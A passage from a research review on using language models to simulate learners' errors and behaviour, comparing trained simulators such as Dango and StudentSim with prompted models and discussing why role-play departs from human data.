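| llm-jp-3 | 0.0249 / 0.0153 | 0.0487 / 0.0593 | 0.6982 / 0.7847 |

Dango was closer to the students than the unfiltered model on every measure. On BCD, which registers the number of errors, the two models are almost tied against the essays (0.2467 and 0.2502), but the unfiltered model probably made too few errors and Dango too many. If the unfiltered model's error rate was below the students' for every feature, its total error rate was 60% of theirs in the essays and 41% of theirs in the interviews. The students' error rate would then be 1.46 times as high in the interviews as in the essays. The prompted models' scores imply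 almost exactly the same ratio, so the assumption is probably right. With that ratio, Dango's two scores are possible only if its total error rate was between about 1.1 and 1.65 times the students' rate in the essays, which is too high for an essay but roughly right for an interview.

Prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as Dango overall, so training a model from scratch brought no clear gain in realism, but it did allow a controlled comparison. Dango and the unfiltered model differ only in their Japanese training text, so the difference in their mistakes shows how stray English affects a simulated learner. Prompting GPT-5.5 can't show this, because nobody knows which parts of its training its performance draws on. The evidence is still limited, because each model was trained only once and the results have no margins of error.

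### Japanese mistakes or any learner's mistakes

If Dango's mistakes come from Japanese, they should resemble those of Japanese speakers more than those of other learners. Matta and colleagues compared Dango with essays by speakers of four languages:

| Learners' L1 | Usage JSD | Error-rate JSD | Error-rate BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.0104 | 0.0110 | 0.2467 |
| Korean | 0.0111 | 0.0094 | 0.1078 |
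| Mandarin | 0.0140 | 0.0161 | 0.3509 |
| Thai | 0.0155 | 0.0221 | 0.1272 |

Dango's errors were closer to Korean speakers' than to Japanese speakers' by both measures. The researchers consider this evidence of transfer, because Korean resembles Japanese in word order and the use of particles. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass, since a match with either group now counts as a success. It also can't explain why Dango was closer to Thai speakers than to Japanese speakers on BCD, since the researchers rank Thai as one of the two languages least like Japanese. BCD depends heavily on how many errors a group makes, so the Korean and Thai students may simply have made about as many as Dango did.

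The results from the interviews, which cover seven L1s, are also mixed. By error-rate JSD, Korean speakers were again the closest (0.0180), followed by Japanese speakers (0.0214), while Malay and Cantonese speakers were about twice as far away. This fits the explanation fairly well. But in usage, Malay speakers were the closest after Japanese speakers, even though Malay shares the bottom rank with Thai.

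The measures may also be too coarse to detect transfer from Japanese. None of the seven features is article use, the best-known difficulty for Japanese speakers. Some of Dango's individual mistakes are better evidence of transfer. It translated a sentence meaning "This TV show is educational" as "This TV shows is studying", because the Japanese idiom contains the word for study. A Thai speaker would have no reason to make that mistake, whereas almost anyone could write "I watch TV at evening". Counting literal translations from Japanese would be a better test of transfer than comparing error rates.

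The most direct test of whether the errors come from the L1 would be to build a Korean version of Dango, trained on filtered Korean text and then on the same lessons with Korean explanations. If they do, the Korean version should match Korean learners more closely than Dango does, and Dango should be the closer match to Japanese learners. Matta and colleagues studied only one language pair and left others to future work.

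### Training on one student's past work

StudentSim aims for individual fidelity, with a separate simulator for each student, but most students leave too little work to train on. In the part of EFCAMDAT used, the median learner wrote three essays. Yang and colleagues therefore trained in two stages, starting from Qwen3-4B, a small general model. The first stage used work by many students to teach the model how learners in general behave. The second continued training on one student's own work. For English writing, they used 7,800 records from 200 learners in the first stage and 73 records per learner in the second.

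They did the same for chess players on the website Lichess and for pupils answering mathematics problems. An experiment with three chess players supports the first stage. When the researchers replaced the pooled games with one player's own games, repeated to give the same amount of training, the share of moves predicted correctly fell from 51% to 46%.

The researchers then tested 15 learners of English, 30 chess players and 15 pupils on work done later than the training material. All the language models also received a profile of the student. For a writer, this included nationality, level, recent essay topics and a count of common errors. The scores run from 0 to 1:

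| Task | Comparison model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: density match | 0.513 (untrained Qwen3-4B) | 0.472 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Chess: same move as the player | 0.454 (Maia2) | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics: same answer as the pupil | 0.492 (untrained Qwen3-4B) | 0.512 | 0.612 | 0.638 |

The essay result counts against prompting, because GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models of early 2026, did no better than a 4-billion-parameter model when both were given a list of each learner's typical errors. Training improved the density match by about 0.05, much more than the standard deviation of 0.005 across repeated training runs. But the measure has no human baseline, so an average of 0.562 could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

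The researchers also chose the 15 learners from among the most active users. Each had written between 84 and 141 essays, so the result may not hold for learners who have written only a few.

The chess comparison with GPT-5.4 favors StudentSim, because StudentSim's prompt included predictions from Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of human players of a given strength. The prompt listed Maia2's five most likely moves with their probabilities. The researchers left this list out of the GPT models' prompts to keep Maia2's predictions from influencing their scores. With the list, GPT-5.4 could have doubled its score just by copying the first move. Maia2 is a fairer comparison, and StudentSim beat it by six percentage points.

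The mathematics results lack a comparison with a program that always chooses the correct answer. Pupils answered 70.6% of the test problems correctly, so such a program would score 0.706, more than any of the models, without knowing anything about the pupil. StudentSim may still have predicted some of the wrong answers, which that program never would, but the overall score does not show how many.

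Much of a simulator's gain over a prompted model could come from the first stage of training, so the gain does not prove that the simulator has learned one particular student's habits. Researchers could check this by testing each student's simulator on another student's errors. If Aiko's simulator predicts Kenji's errors as well as Kenji's own does, the second stage has taught the simulators nothing specific to each student. Yang and colleagues do give one example in which simulators matched individual players. Three players made different moves in the same chess position, and each player's simulator predicted that player's move, whereas Maia2 gave the same move for all three.

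### Rewarding the right answer

Yang and colleagues also measure how the simulator responds to guidance. The simulator sees a task, the student's wrong answer and a tutor's comment, and then answers again. It scores a point only if the new answer matches the chess engine's best move, the teacher's correction of a phrase, or the right answer to the mathematics problem. StudentSim outscored GPT-5.4 in chess (0.907 to 0.719), writing (0.642 to 0.595) and mathematics (0.918 to 0.710).

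These scores do not measure fidelity. Real pupils do not find the right answer nine times out of ten after a single comment, and amateur chess players do not find the engine's best move that often. The data do not record what students did after guidance. In training, every example with a tutor's comment ended with the correct answer, so StudentSim learned to give it. In a chess experiment, StudentSim found the best move after guidance 17% of the time when trained without such examples, and 83% of the time when they made up only 2.5% of its training examples.

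A simulated student who corrected every answer regardless of the tutor's comment would score perfectly on this measure but zero on the Selective Flip Score, which penalizes corrections after irrelevant feedback. The two views are compatible in principle, because an ideal student would correct an answer after a relevant comment and keep it after an irrelevant one. But Yang and colleagues tested only relevant comments.

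The problem is probably worse in mathematics than in chess. A mathematics problem has four options, one of which the tutor has just ruled out, and a model that can do the mathematics may not need the tutor's comment. A chess position typically has about thirty legal moves, so a simulator needs information from the tutor to find the best one. StudentSim's chess scores depended on how much the tutor revealed. The simulator found the best move 99.6% of the time when the tutor explained the mistake and the correction, and 76.5% when the tutor only asked leading questions.

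Yang and colleagues defend their choice by citing a tradition in educational testing that measures what a learner can do with help. They also argue that a simulator used to train a tutor must move in the direction the tutor intends, or the tutor gets no useful signal. They accept that whether the simulator reacts as a real student would is a separate question, which would require controlled studies. The argument about the signal is only partly right, because a tutor in training will also give bad advice, and if the simulated student gets the answer right anyway, the tutor is rewarded for that advice.

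The same trained model scored 0.565 on a subset of 315 guided mathematics problems the first time and 0.952 the second. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to small rounding differences in the hardware and say that the score on the full set of 879 is stable. Rounding should change only answers that were nearly tied, so a jump of 39 percentage points needs a better explanation.

### A chess tutor trained with simulated students

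If a simulated student is realistic enough, a tutor that learns to help it should also help people. Yang and colleagues tested this with a chess tutor based on an 8-billion-parameter model. The tutor saw a position in which a real player had made a bad move, and wrote advice. The simulated student read the advice and chose a new move. A chess engine calculated how much better the new move was, and reinforcement learning made the tutor more likely to give advice that led to large improvements. One tutor trained with StudentSim as the student, another with GPT-5.4, and a third had no reinforcement learning.

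Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it:

| Tutor | No seriously misleading statement | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim was the best on all three, but its reward had two components that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. The full reward was

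reward = tanh(improvement / 500) × style × accuracy

The improvement is measured in hundredths of a pawn and limited to between −1,500 and 1,500. The style factor is 1 if the advice is clearly Socratic (teaching by asking questions) and shrinks as the advice becomes less so. The accuracy factor shrinks when the advice seems to misdescribe the board, for example by naming a piece that isn't there. If the advice leads to an improvement of 500, the first factor is 0.76. If that advice is accurate but has a 50% chance of being Socratic, the style factor is 0.37 and the reward falls to 0.76 × 0.37 = 0.28.

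Raters found that the StudentSim tutor improved most on factual accuracy and on how well its advice suited a student who prefers Socratic teaching, which are the two qualities the extra components reward. On the general quality of the guidance, its lead over the GPT-5.4 tutor was only 0.23 points. The experiment therefore can't show that a more realistic student produced a better tutor. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra components are part of StudentSim's advantage, because they are computed from the model's internal activity, which GPT-5.4 does not expose. But both components score only the tutor's text, so the researchers could have computed them with StudentSim and multiplied GPT-5.4's reward by them too.

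Even a clean result would provide little evidence about individual students, because the tutor trained with the first-stage simulator, which represents chess players in general. The raters also judged the advice by reading it, so nobody knows whether players would learn more from it.

### Essays with the mistakes marked

Most generators trained on learners' essays use only the essays, but Nguyen also used the corrections in learner corpora. Nguyen trained Qwen2-7B to write each essay with its mistakes marked, so that a missing article appears with a label for the type of error and the word that should be there. A program then removes the marks and leaves the mistakes. Nguyen built one generator for each of three corpora (CLC FCE, Write and Improve, and ELLIPSE) and trained a second set on the same essays without the marks.

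The mix of errors in the marked essays was mostly close to that in the real ones. In CLC FCE, missing determiners (words such as "a" and "the") made up 5.4% of the real errors and 8.4% of the generated ones. But the generated essays usually had too few errors per 100 words, especially at the lower levels. At C2 in Write and Improve, the real and generated essays had almost the same error rate. GPT-4o made too many errors when it played a Japanese learner, whereas these essays usually had too few, so training does not automatically produce the right number.

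The error counts need some caution. People marked the errors in the real CLC FCE essays, but the counts for the generated essays appear to come from the generator's own marks, which are sometimes wrong. In one sample, the generator marked the correct phrase "practise swimming" as an error. Nguyen also compared only the marked essays with real ones, so it is unknown whether the ordinary generators' mistakes were any less realistic.

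The main test was whether the generated essays could replace real ones for training an automatic essay scorer. Nguyen trained BERT as the scorer on real essays, generated essays with marked errors, or ordinary generated essays, and tested each version on new real essays. Kappa measures the scorer's agreement with human graders and gives extra weight to large disagreements. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

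| Test essays | Measure | Trained on real essays | Errors marked | Ordinary generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLC FCE | Average error, 0–20 scale (lower is better) | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| CLC FCE | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Write and Improve | Correct CEFR level | 72.7% | 69.8% | 58.8% |
| Write and Improve | Kappa | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ELLIPSE | Average error, 1–5 scale (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
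| ELLIPSE | Kappa | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Marking the errors helped on 11 of Nguyen's 12 measures, but the gain was large only for Write and Improve. Each figure comes from a single training run with between 1,725 and 3,480 essays. When Nguyen used 50, 100 or 200 essays and repeated each run five times, neither marked nor ordinary generated essays were consistently better. With 200 essays from Write and Improve, scorers trained on either kind had the same accuracy, about 59%. The scorer trained on 3,480 ordinary essays was also about 59% accurate, so the large gap in the table may partly reflect one poor run.

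Generating essays also still requires real ones. Even when the scorer had only 50 generated essays, the generator had trained on the full set of real essays.

### Errors added to finished essays

Another method is to have a model write correct essays and add the mistakes afterward. Qwaider, Alhafni and colleagues (2025) did this for Arabic in *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection*, using GPT-4o to write 3,040 essays across the six CEFR levels. They based the errors on 214 essays by university students who are native Arabic speakers, so the study concerns developing writers, not second-language learners.

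Prompting gave the researchers little control over the result. They described the typical vocabulary, sentence length and grammar of each level to GPT-4o, but its essays matched the profile of the intended level only 27.5% of the time. They then told it how many errors of each type to add. It often left out some types, such as wrongly split or joined words, and the resulting mix was very different from the one they requested, so they had to request one type at a time.

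One alternative to prompting is a small model trained to predict, for each word in a correct sentence, what kind of error a writer would most likely make there. A table of real corrections then supplies the most common form of that error. This bases the errors on real data, but always choosing the most common form leaves out the rarer ones.

The researchers added each set of essays to the real ones and trained a scorer. They tested it on 33 real essays, first against the average of three raters and then against the three individual ratings:

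| Training essays | Correct level | Kappa, average rating | Kappa, individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 19 of 33 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Plus error-free GPT-4o essays | 20 of 33 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Plus errors from the trained model | 19 of 33 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Plus errors from GPT-4o | 19 of 33 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Plus errors from GPT-4o, given an example | 19 of 33 | 0.17 | 0.96 |

Qwaider and colleagues conclude that the trained model imitates writers' mistakes more reliably. The kappas in the first column support this conclusion, but those in the second reverse the order, and the error-free essays do as well as any others there. The test set has 33 essays, so moving one or two of them to another level could change the ranking.

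For second-language English, adding errors to a finished essay also can't reproduce avoidance, where learners leave out constructions they find difficult. An essay by GPT-4o will still contain plenty of relative clauses after errors are added. Nguyen's generator produces sentences and mistakes together, so it can at least learn that weak writers prefer simple constructions.

### Useful essays and realistic essays

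A scorer needs training essays that differ by level in the same way real essays do, but they need not resemble real essays in other respects. Suppose a generator writes short essays with simple words for weak writers and long essays with rarer words for strong ones, but makes none of the kinds of mistakes real learners make. A scorer trained on these essays could still do quite well on real ones by grading on length and vocabulary, which also distinguish real writers. The same essays would mislead a teacher who used them to learn about typical mistakes.

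The results for CLC FCE show that essays can be more useful for training a scorer without being more realistic. The scorer trained on Nguyen's generated, marked essays had a slightly smaller average error than the one trained on real essays, although generated essays can't be more realistic than real ones. But the result depends on the measure, because the scorer trained on real essays had a clearly better rank correlation (0.68 against 0.60), which shows whether a scorer puts essays in the right order.

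A poor result is also ambiguous, since the generated essays may be unrealistic or may only repeat what the real ones already contain. Nguyen's experiment replaced real essays with generated ones instead of adding to them, which makes a poor result easier to interpret. The gap for ELLIPSE suggests that its generated essays lack something that matters for grading. Nguyen found much repetition in them, including one sample that made the same claim over and over.

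Each of Nguyen's marks includes the correction, which makes a better experiment possible. A researcher could use the corrections to make a corrected copy of every generated essay, with the same content and almost the same length, and train a second scorer on the copies. If the second scorer graded real essays as well as the one trained on the uncorrected essays, the simulated mistakes would not be the reason the generated essays were useful.

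## Why prompted role-play departs from the human data

Training on learners' work can bring a model's output closer to the human data, but this doesn't explain why prompting alone falls short. Researchers have proposed at least six causes. Several may operate at once, but they would produce different failures. The best evidence comes from experiments that change a suspected cause and measure the effect on the output.

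| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses knowledge that the learner lacks | Too few errors, and more realistic ones when the knowledge is out of reach | Experiments that withhold information |
| Instruction tuning favors correct, typical and uniform answers | More variety in the same model before tuning | Comparisons of models before and after tuning |
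| The prompt says too little about the learner | A closer match with a fuller description | Experiments that change the prompt |
| The model reproduces a stereotype of the group's errors | Too many well-known errors and too few others | Mostly inferred from the output |
| Training data contain little learner text | A closer match after training on more of it | Inferred, since such training also changes other things |
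| Sampling settings narrow the output | A good average with too little spread, and more spread at other settings | Experiments that change the settings |

### Knowledge the learner should not have

A model that plays a beginner still has everything it learned in training. This could explain why the simulated Norwegian fifth-graders answered at least 96% of the reading questions correctly.

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models can hold back a fact that appears in their own prompt. In one scene, a game character who doesn't know Spanish hears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. Each scene has a second version with a different object and place, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

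Characters played by 11 open-weight models revealed what was said in a language the character did not know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For speech the character could not hear, the difference was 72 points. But most of the models answered correctly when asked whether the character could hear or understand the speech. One character replied, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was.

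Most newer commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 5 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36. Some of the good results depended on the prompt's format. In one set of scenes, a different format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points.

When Zhang replaced each hidden event with the part of it that the character could observe, the average leak in the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero. This is strong evidence that the hidden information caused the leak. But a beginner who hasn't learned the past tense can't just leave it out, as a character can with a secret, and has to write something in its place. Removing information from the prompt also can't remove the model's knowledge of English grammar, which is stored in its weights.

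Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether stored knowledge affects how models role-play people who lack it. Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families played people who had never heard of certain real substances, brands and organizations. They rated each real item and an invented counterpart from 1 to 7, such as psyllium husk, a fiber supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". When the researchers asked two of the models whether they recognized the real items, the simulated people always said no. But across all five models, the simulated people rated real items with favorable facts higher than their counterparts, by 0.32 points on average.

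Household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points below their twins, so the leak can include facts the model learned about an item as well as recognition that its name is real. However, Lee and colleagues had no human raters. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because "husk" is a real word, so some of the 0.32 could match how people would respond.

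Matta and colleagues' comparison is the closest test for learners. Keeping most English out of Dango's training data made its errors more realistic, and prompting can't make that change to a model that is already trained.

### Models told to do badly at mathematics

If models failed to role-play learners only because of what they know, a model that can solve a problem should be unable to get it wrong on request. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K and repeated each test three times. The prompt described a middle-school student who makes careless errors, lacks confidence, struggles with mental arithmetic and gets anxious. The researchers also instructed the models to make realistic mistakes and label them in comments.

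In one variation, the prompt also included a sample answer by a weak student. In another, the model reviewed its first answer, considered whether it suited the student, and revised it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No role | Weak student | With sample answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
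| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most models lost less than 5% in the basic weak-student role, but in their figures only three of the seven did. The other four lost between 12 and 29 percentage points. The incorrect sample answer made the students better at mathematics in four models and worse in two.

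o1, which reasons at length before it answers, never did any worse as a weak student. It did change its style, however. GPT-4o rated the contrast between each model's strong and weak students from 1 to 3, and o1 scored 2.7. Its weak students hesitated and miscalculated, then noticed the mistake and ended with the right answer. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to check and correct their work. This is plausible, but they had no version of o1 without that training to compare.

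Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99% of the problems in one case and 27% in another, depending on how strongly the prompts pushed it to play a learner. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so a model can know the answer and still get it wrong.

A lower score doesn't make the simulated student more realistic. The prompt set no target score, and no real students solved the problems, so we can't tell whether 74% or 27% is closer to how real students would score. The researchers say they were testing whether models follow such instructions, not trying to imitate real students.

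### How much the prompt has to say

In early trials, Senthil Kumar and colleagues told the models in a single sentence that the student was above or below average at mathematics. The output was the same either way, so they wrote a longer description.

Adding detail to the prompt can make the role-play less faithful. When the prompt described the student's race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a weak student rose from 74% to between 88% and 90%. After revision, its accuracy was about 90% with the description and 27% without it. The description was irrelevant to the mathematics and apparently distracted the model from making mistakes.

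Detail about skills is more useful. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) told Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o which mathematics skills a student had and lacked. They tested every combination of four skills in grade 4 and three in grade 5, with 100 multiple-choice questions per grade. The target was 100% correct for each skill the student had and 0% for each missing one.

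The typical gap between target and result, measured as root-mean-square error, would average about 0.65 for a model that ignored the profile and answered everything correctly. Instructions alone or examples alone did only slightly better, at 0.46 to 0.59. Combining instructions and examples reduced the gap to 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5, which shows that a prompt can control which kinds of questions a model gets wrong.

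But the target is unrealistic for a student. With four options, a student who lacks a skill will still guess correctly about a quarter of the time, so to score 0%, a model has to work out the right answer and avoid it. A student who had mastered two of the four skills and guessed on the other two would have a gap of 0.18, which is worse than the models' result. Apartsin and colleagues did not compare the models with real students. Zhou and colleagues did, and their skill profiles also brought simulated results much closer to the real ones.

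Essays are harder to control. Do and colleagues requested school essays with particular scores for qualities such as content and word choice, then graded the results with an automatic scorer. When the prompt described strong and weak writing in general terms, GPT-5.4's essays hardly matched the requested scores, with a kappa of 0.19. Providing official descriptions of each score and five sample essays raised kappa to 0.42.

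With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.57. Its agreement averaged 0.70 for qualities related to content but only 0.46 for form, such as organization, sentence fluency and spelling. A fuller prompt apparently gives a model more information about the content of a weak student's writing than about its form.

A lack of information also can't explain every failure. In the tutoring chats, Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the conversation it had to predict, and it still did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models on most measures.

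### Specifying what a learner knows

Yuan and colleagues attribute the failures to a "competence paradox". Developers train a model to be capable and to correct itself, then ask it to act like someone with partial knowledge. The model can't forget a method on request, so expert knowledge still shapes its answers. Its mistakes may be superficial changes to an expert's solution, whereas a real student's mistakes often follow from a stable misconception.

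They conclude that builders should write down what the simulated learner can use at a given moment, where the errors come from, and how these change. For Ben, who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, the description might include whole-number addition but not common denominators. It would give his wrong rule as the source of his errors. It might also say that he starts to doubt the rule when someone shows him that 2/5 is less than 1/2.

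The simulated Ben should then write 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5 as reliably as he writes 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. He should keep the rule through a conversation until he has a reason to give it up, and he should answer questions on other subjects at his usual level. Yuan and colleagues propose that every study report how fully it has specified the learner, on this scale:

| Level | What the builder specifies |
|---|---|
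| E0 | Nothing definite about what the learner knows |
| E1 | A fixed set of knowledge, skills or errors |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal, such as progress through a course |
| E3 | Misconceptions or incomplete methods that cause the errors |
| E4 | A state of knowledge, and the way it changes, based on data from real learners |

A prompt that only names a Japanese learner at level B1 would count as E0, and Zhou and colleagues' skill profiles would count as E1. StudentSim learned from real students' work but not from their reactions to teaching, so it would not fully qualify as E4.

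The argument is incomplete because it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 27% while o1 stayed at 99%, or why some simulated learners make too many errors. A model also may not follow even a clear specification. When Ross and Andreas named the exact misconception in the prompt, GPT-4.1 picked the matching wrong answer only 66% of the time.

The specification is more useful for finding out what went wrong. If the builder has written down Ben's rule, 2/9 counts as a success and the correct answer, 9/20, counts as a failure. Without the rule, either answer could pass as a pupil's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested their proposal.

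They also recommend combining the language model with a separate record of what the learner knows, so that control doesn't depend on the prompt alone. Balog and Bakken imposed a simple limit of this kind by removing the reading text before the model answered. This corrected the scores but not the pattern of which questions were difficult.

### Exaggerated mistakes and missing data

GPT-4o made far too many errors when it played Japanese speakers of English. Leaked knowledge can't explain this, because it should make a simulated learner too accurate. The model may instead be reproducing a stereotype built from the mistakes people mention when they describe the group.

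The school essays fit this explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated low-scoring pupils, it greatly exaggerated capitalization errors, which are easy to notice. It also wrote sentences that were much too simple, averaging 1.5 clauses to the pupils' 3.2. The pupils' sentences may be long partly because weak writers leave out periods. Claude seems to have combined two popular ideas of bad writing, short sentences and sloppy typing.

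If the exaggeration comes from a stereotype, accurate information about a group's errors should reduce it. The study of computing students by MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues supports this, since GPT-4 produced a realistic mixture of bugs once the prompt described how common each one was. A more direct test would be to ask a model to estimate how often Japanese learners make each type of error, then compare its estimates and its role-play with a learner corpus. If the estimates were accurate but the role-play was not, the model would have the right information without using it in the role-play.

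A stereotype could also form because models see little real learner writing in training, but companies rarely publish enough about their training data to check this. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that models that have only been pretrained can reproduce wrong facts and methods typical of people, so the data must contain at least some human error. It also reports that these models, like instruction-tuned ones, struggle to "unknow" what a given person wouldn't know, so instruction tuning can't be the only reason that knowledge leaks.

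Training on real essays raised a small Qwen model's agreement with the requested scores from a kappa of 0.15 with the best prompt to 0.50, measured on the same test essays. But this doesn't show that a lack of learner text caused the low agreement, because the training may also have weakened the model's bias toward polished English. Some of that bias remained, since the trained model still made far too few grammatical errors when it imitated low-scoring pupils.

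Dango made fairly realistic errors without any learner text in its training, so such text can't be essential.

### Simulating people who are not learners

Most of these causes could affect any simulated group. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with people from more than 130 countries on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions about moral dilemmas, economic choices, political opinions, personality and general knowledge. The models predicted what share of a group would choose each answer, rather than playing individual people.

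A score of 100 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than giving every answer an equal share. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. An even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 58% and 42% is off by 12 points, which is 40% less error, so it scores 40.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Models were best at predicting answers to ordinary opinion surveys and worse at predicting choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often scored below zero on questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies.

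Naming a specific group made the predictions somewhat worse. For five of the strongest models, the average score was 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than when predicting for the general population on the same questions. The drop was small for groups defined by gender (1.2 points), age (1.5) or education (2.6), and larger for political views (5.0) and religious practice (9.9). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

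Larger models usually predicted people better. Among eight models, prediction scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Knowledge therefore seems to help a model predict what people will say, even though it makes people without that knowledge harder to role-play.

### Instruction tuning and disagreement

Instruction tuning often includes preference training, which rewards the answers human raters like best. In theory, this teaches a model to concentrate on one good answer, whereas pretraining teaches it to give some probability to everything people write. Hu and colleagues tested this idea on 13 pairs of models, each made up of a base model (pretrained only) and its instruction-tuned version.

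Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The improvement shrank as people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.94), and on the most divisive questions the base models did better than the tuned ones.

The comparison supports the theory, but two features of the method may exaggerate the pattern. The researchers used the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the two groups differed in how they were measured as well as in their training. The researchers had checked that each method suited its type of model.

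The scoring also favors spread-out predictions on divisive questions. To avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly, the researchers divided each error by the average for the whole data set. As a result, predicting an even split scores close to 100 when people are evenly divided and below zero when they nearly all agree. The base models' predictions were more spread out, so these models would do well on divisive questions even if they had learned nothing about why people disagree.

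Overall, tuning did more good than harm. A statistical analysis attributed a 1.7-point loss to reduced variety and a 6.5-point gain to other effects, probably including a better grasp of the instructions. The researchers did not change variety alone, so this division is less certain than the overall effect. The results also do not show what happens in role-play, because a model may correctly state that 30% of a group would choose B and still choose A every time it plays a member.

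Tuning might also explain why simulated students correct their answers after irrelevant feedback. But Do and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their study can't show whether base models would keep a wrong answer longer.

### The right effect with too little spread

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had 11 models role-play individuals. They repeated nine experiments in operations management, the study of how businesses run, in which people had ordered stock, bid in auctions or forecast demand. They gave the models nearly the same instructions as the human participants.

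The models often reproduced an experiment's main finding. Qwen2.5-72B did so in seven of the nine experiments, but the smallest Qwen model did so in only three. For example, people ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nearly all the models did the same. The models failed most often when four participants had to interpret one another's decisions.

The models were much worse at matching the range of human answers. For the high-profit product, people's orders varied widely, while those of four strong models clustered around a few numbers. In four of the nine experiments, differences in spread accounted for over 70% of the distance between Llama 3.3 70B's answers and those of the human participants. These results might be enough for a researcher who wants to know only the direction of an effect, but not for a company that needs to prepare for unusually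 large orders.

To test whether sampling was responsible for the missing variety, the researchers tried many combinations of temperature and rules for excluding unlikely tokens. The best settings reduced Qwen2.5-32B's distance from the human data by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment. In most experiments, these settings made the model about as realistic as the larger Qwen model at its default settings. Sampling therefore explains some of the missing variety.

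The problem is not easy to fix. The best settings differed between experiments, and the researchers needed the human data to find them. At high temperatures, many runs failed to produce a usable answer, and the researchers left those runs out of the comparison. Random sampling may also work better for generating a single number than a sentence, since it made the replies in the tutoring chats less realistic.

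Some of the uniformity arose because Llama often settled on one quantity and repeated it when demand was uncertain, while people kept adjusting their orders. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first often brought its average closer to the human average but did little to bring the spread closer.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, based on 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. It found that models misrepresent demographic groups and make their members seem too alike. Simulated learners have a similar problem, as their errors can be both exaggerated and repetitive.

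Models show a similar loss of variety when they simulate everyday conversation. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 conversations in which a model played the user of a chatbot, and paired each with a real one. The simulated users differed from the real ones in style and in how the conversation developed, with similar results in English, Chinese and Russian. Models were better at simulating people whose writing already resembled the models' own.

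The same tendency would make weak writers the hardest learners to imitate. Do and colleagues found this pattern even after training a model on real school essays. The model made 84% fewer grammatical errors than the pupils when imitating low-scoring essays, but only 5% fewer when imitating high-scoring ones.
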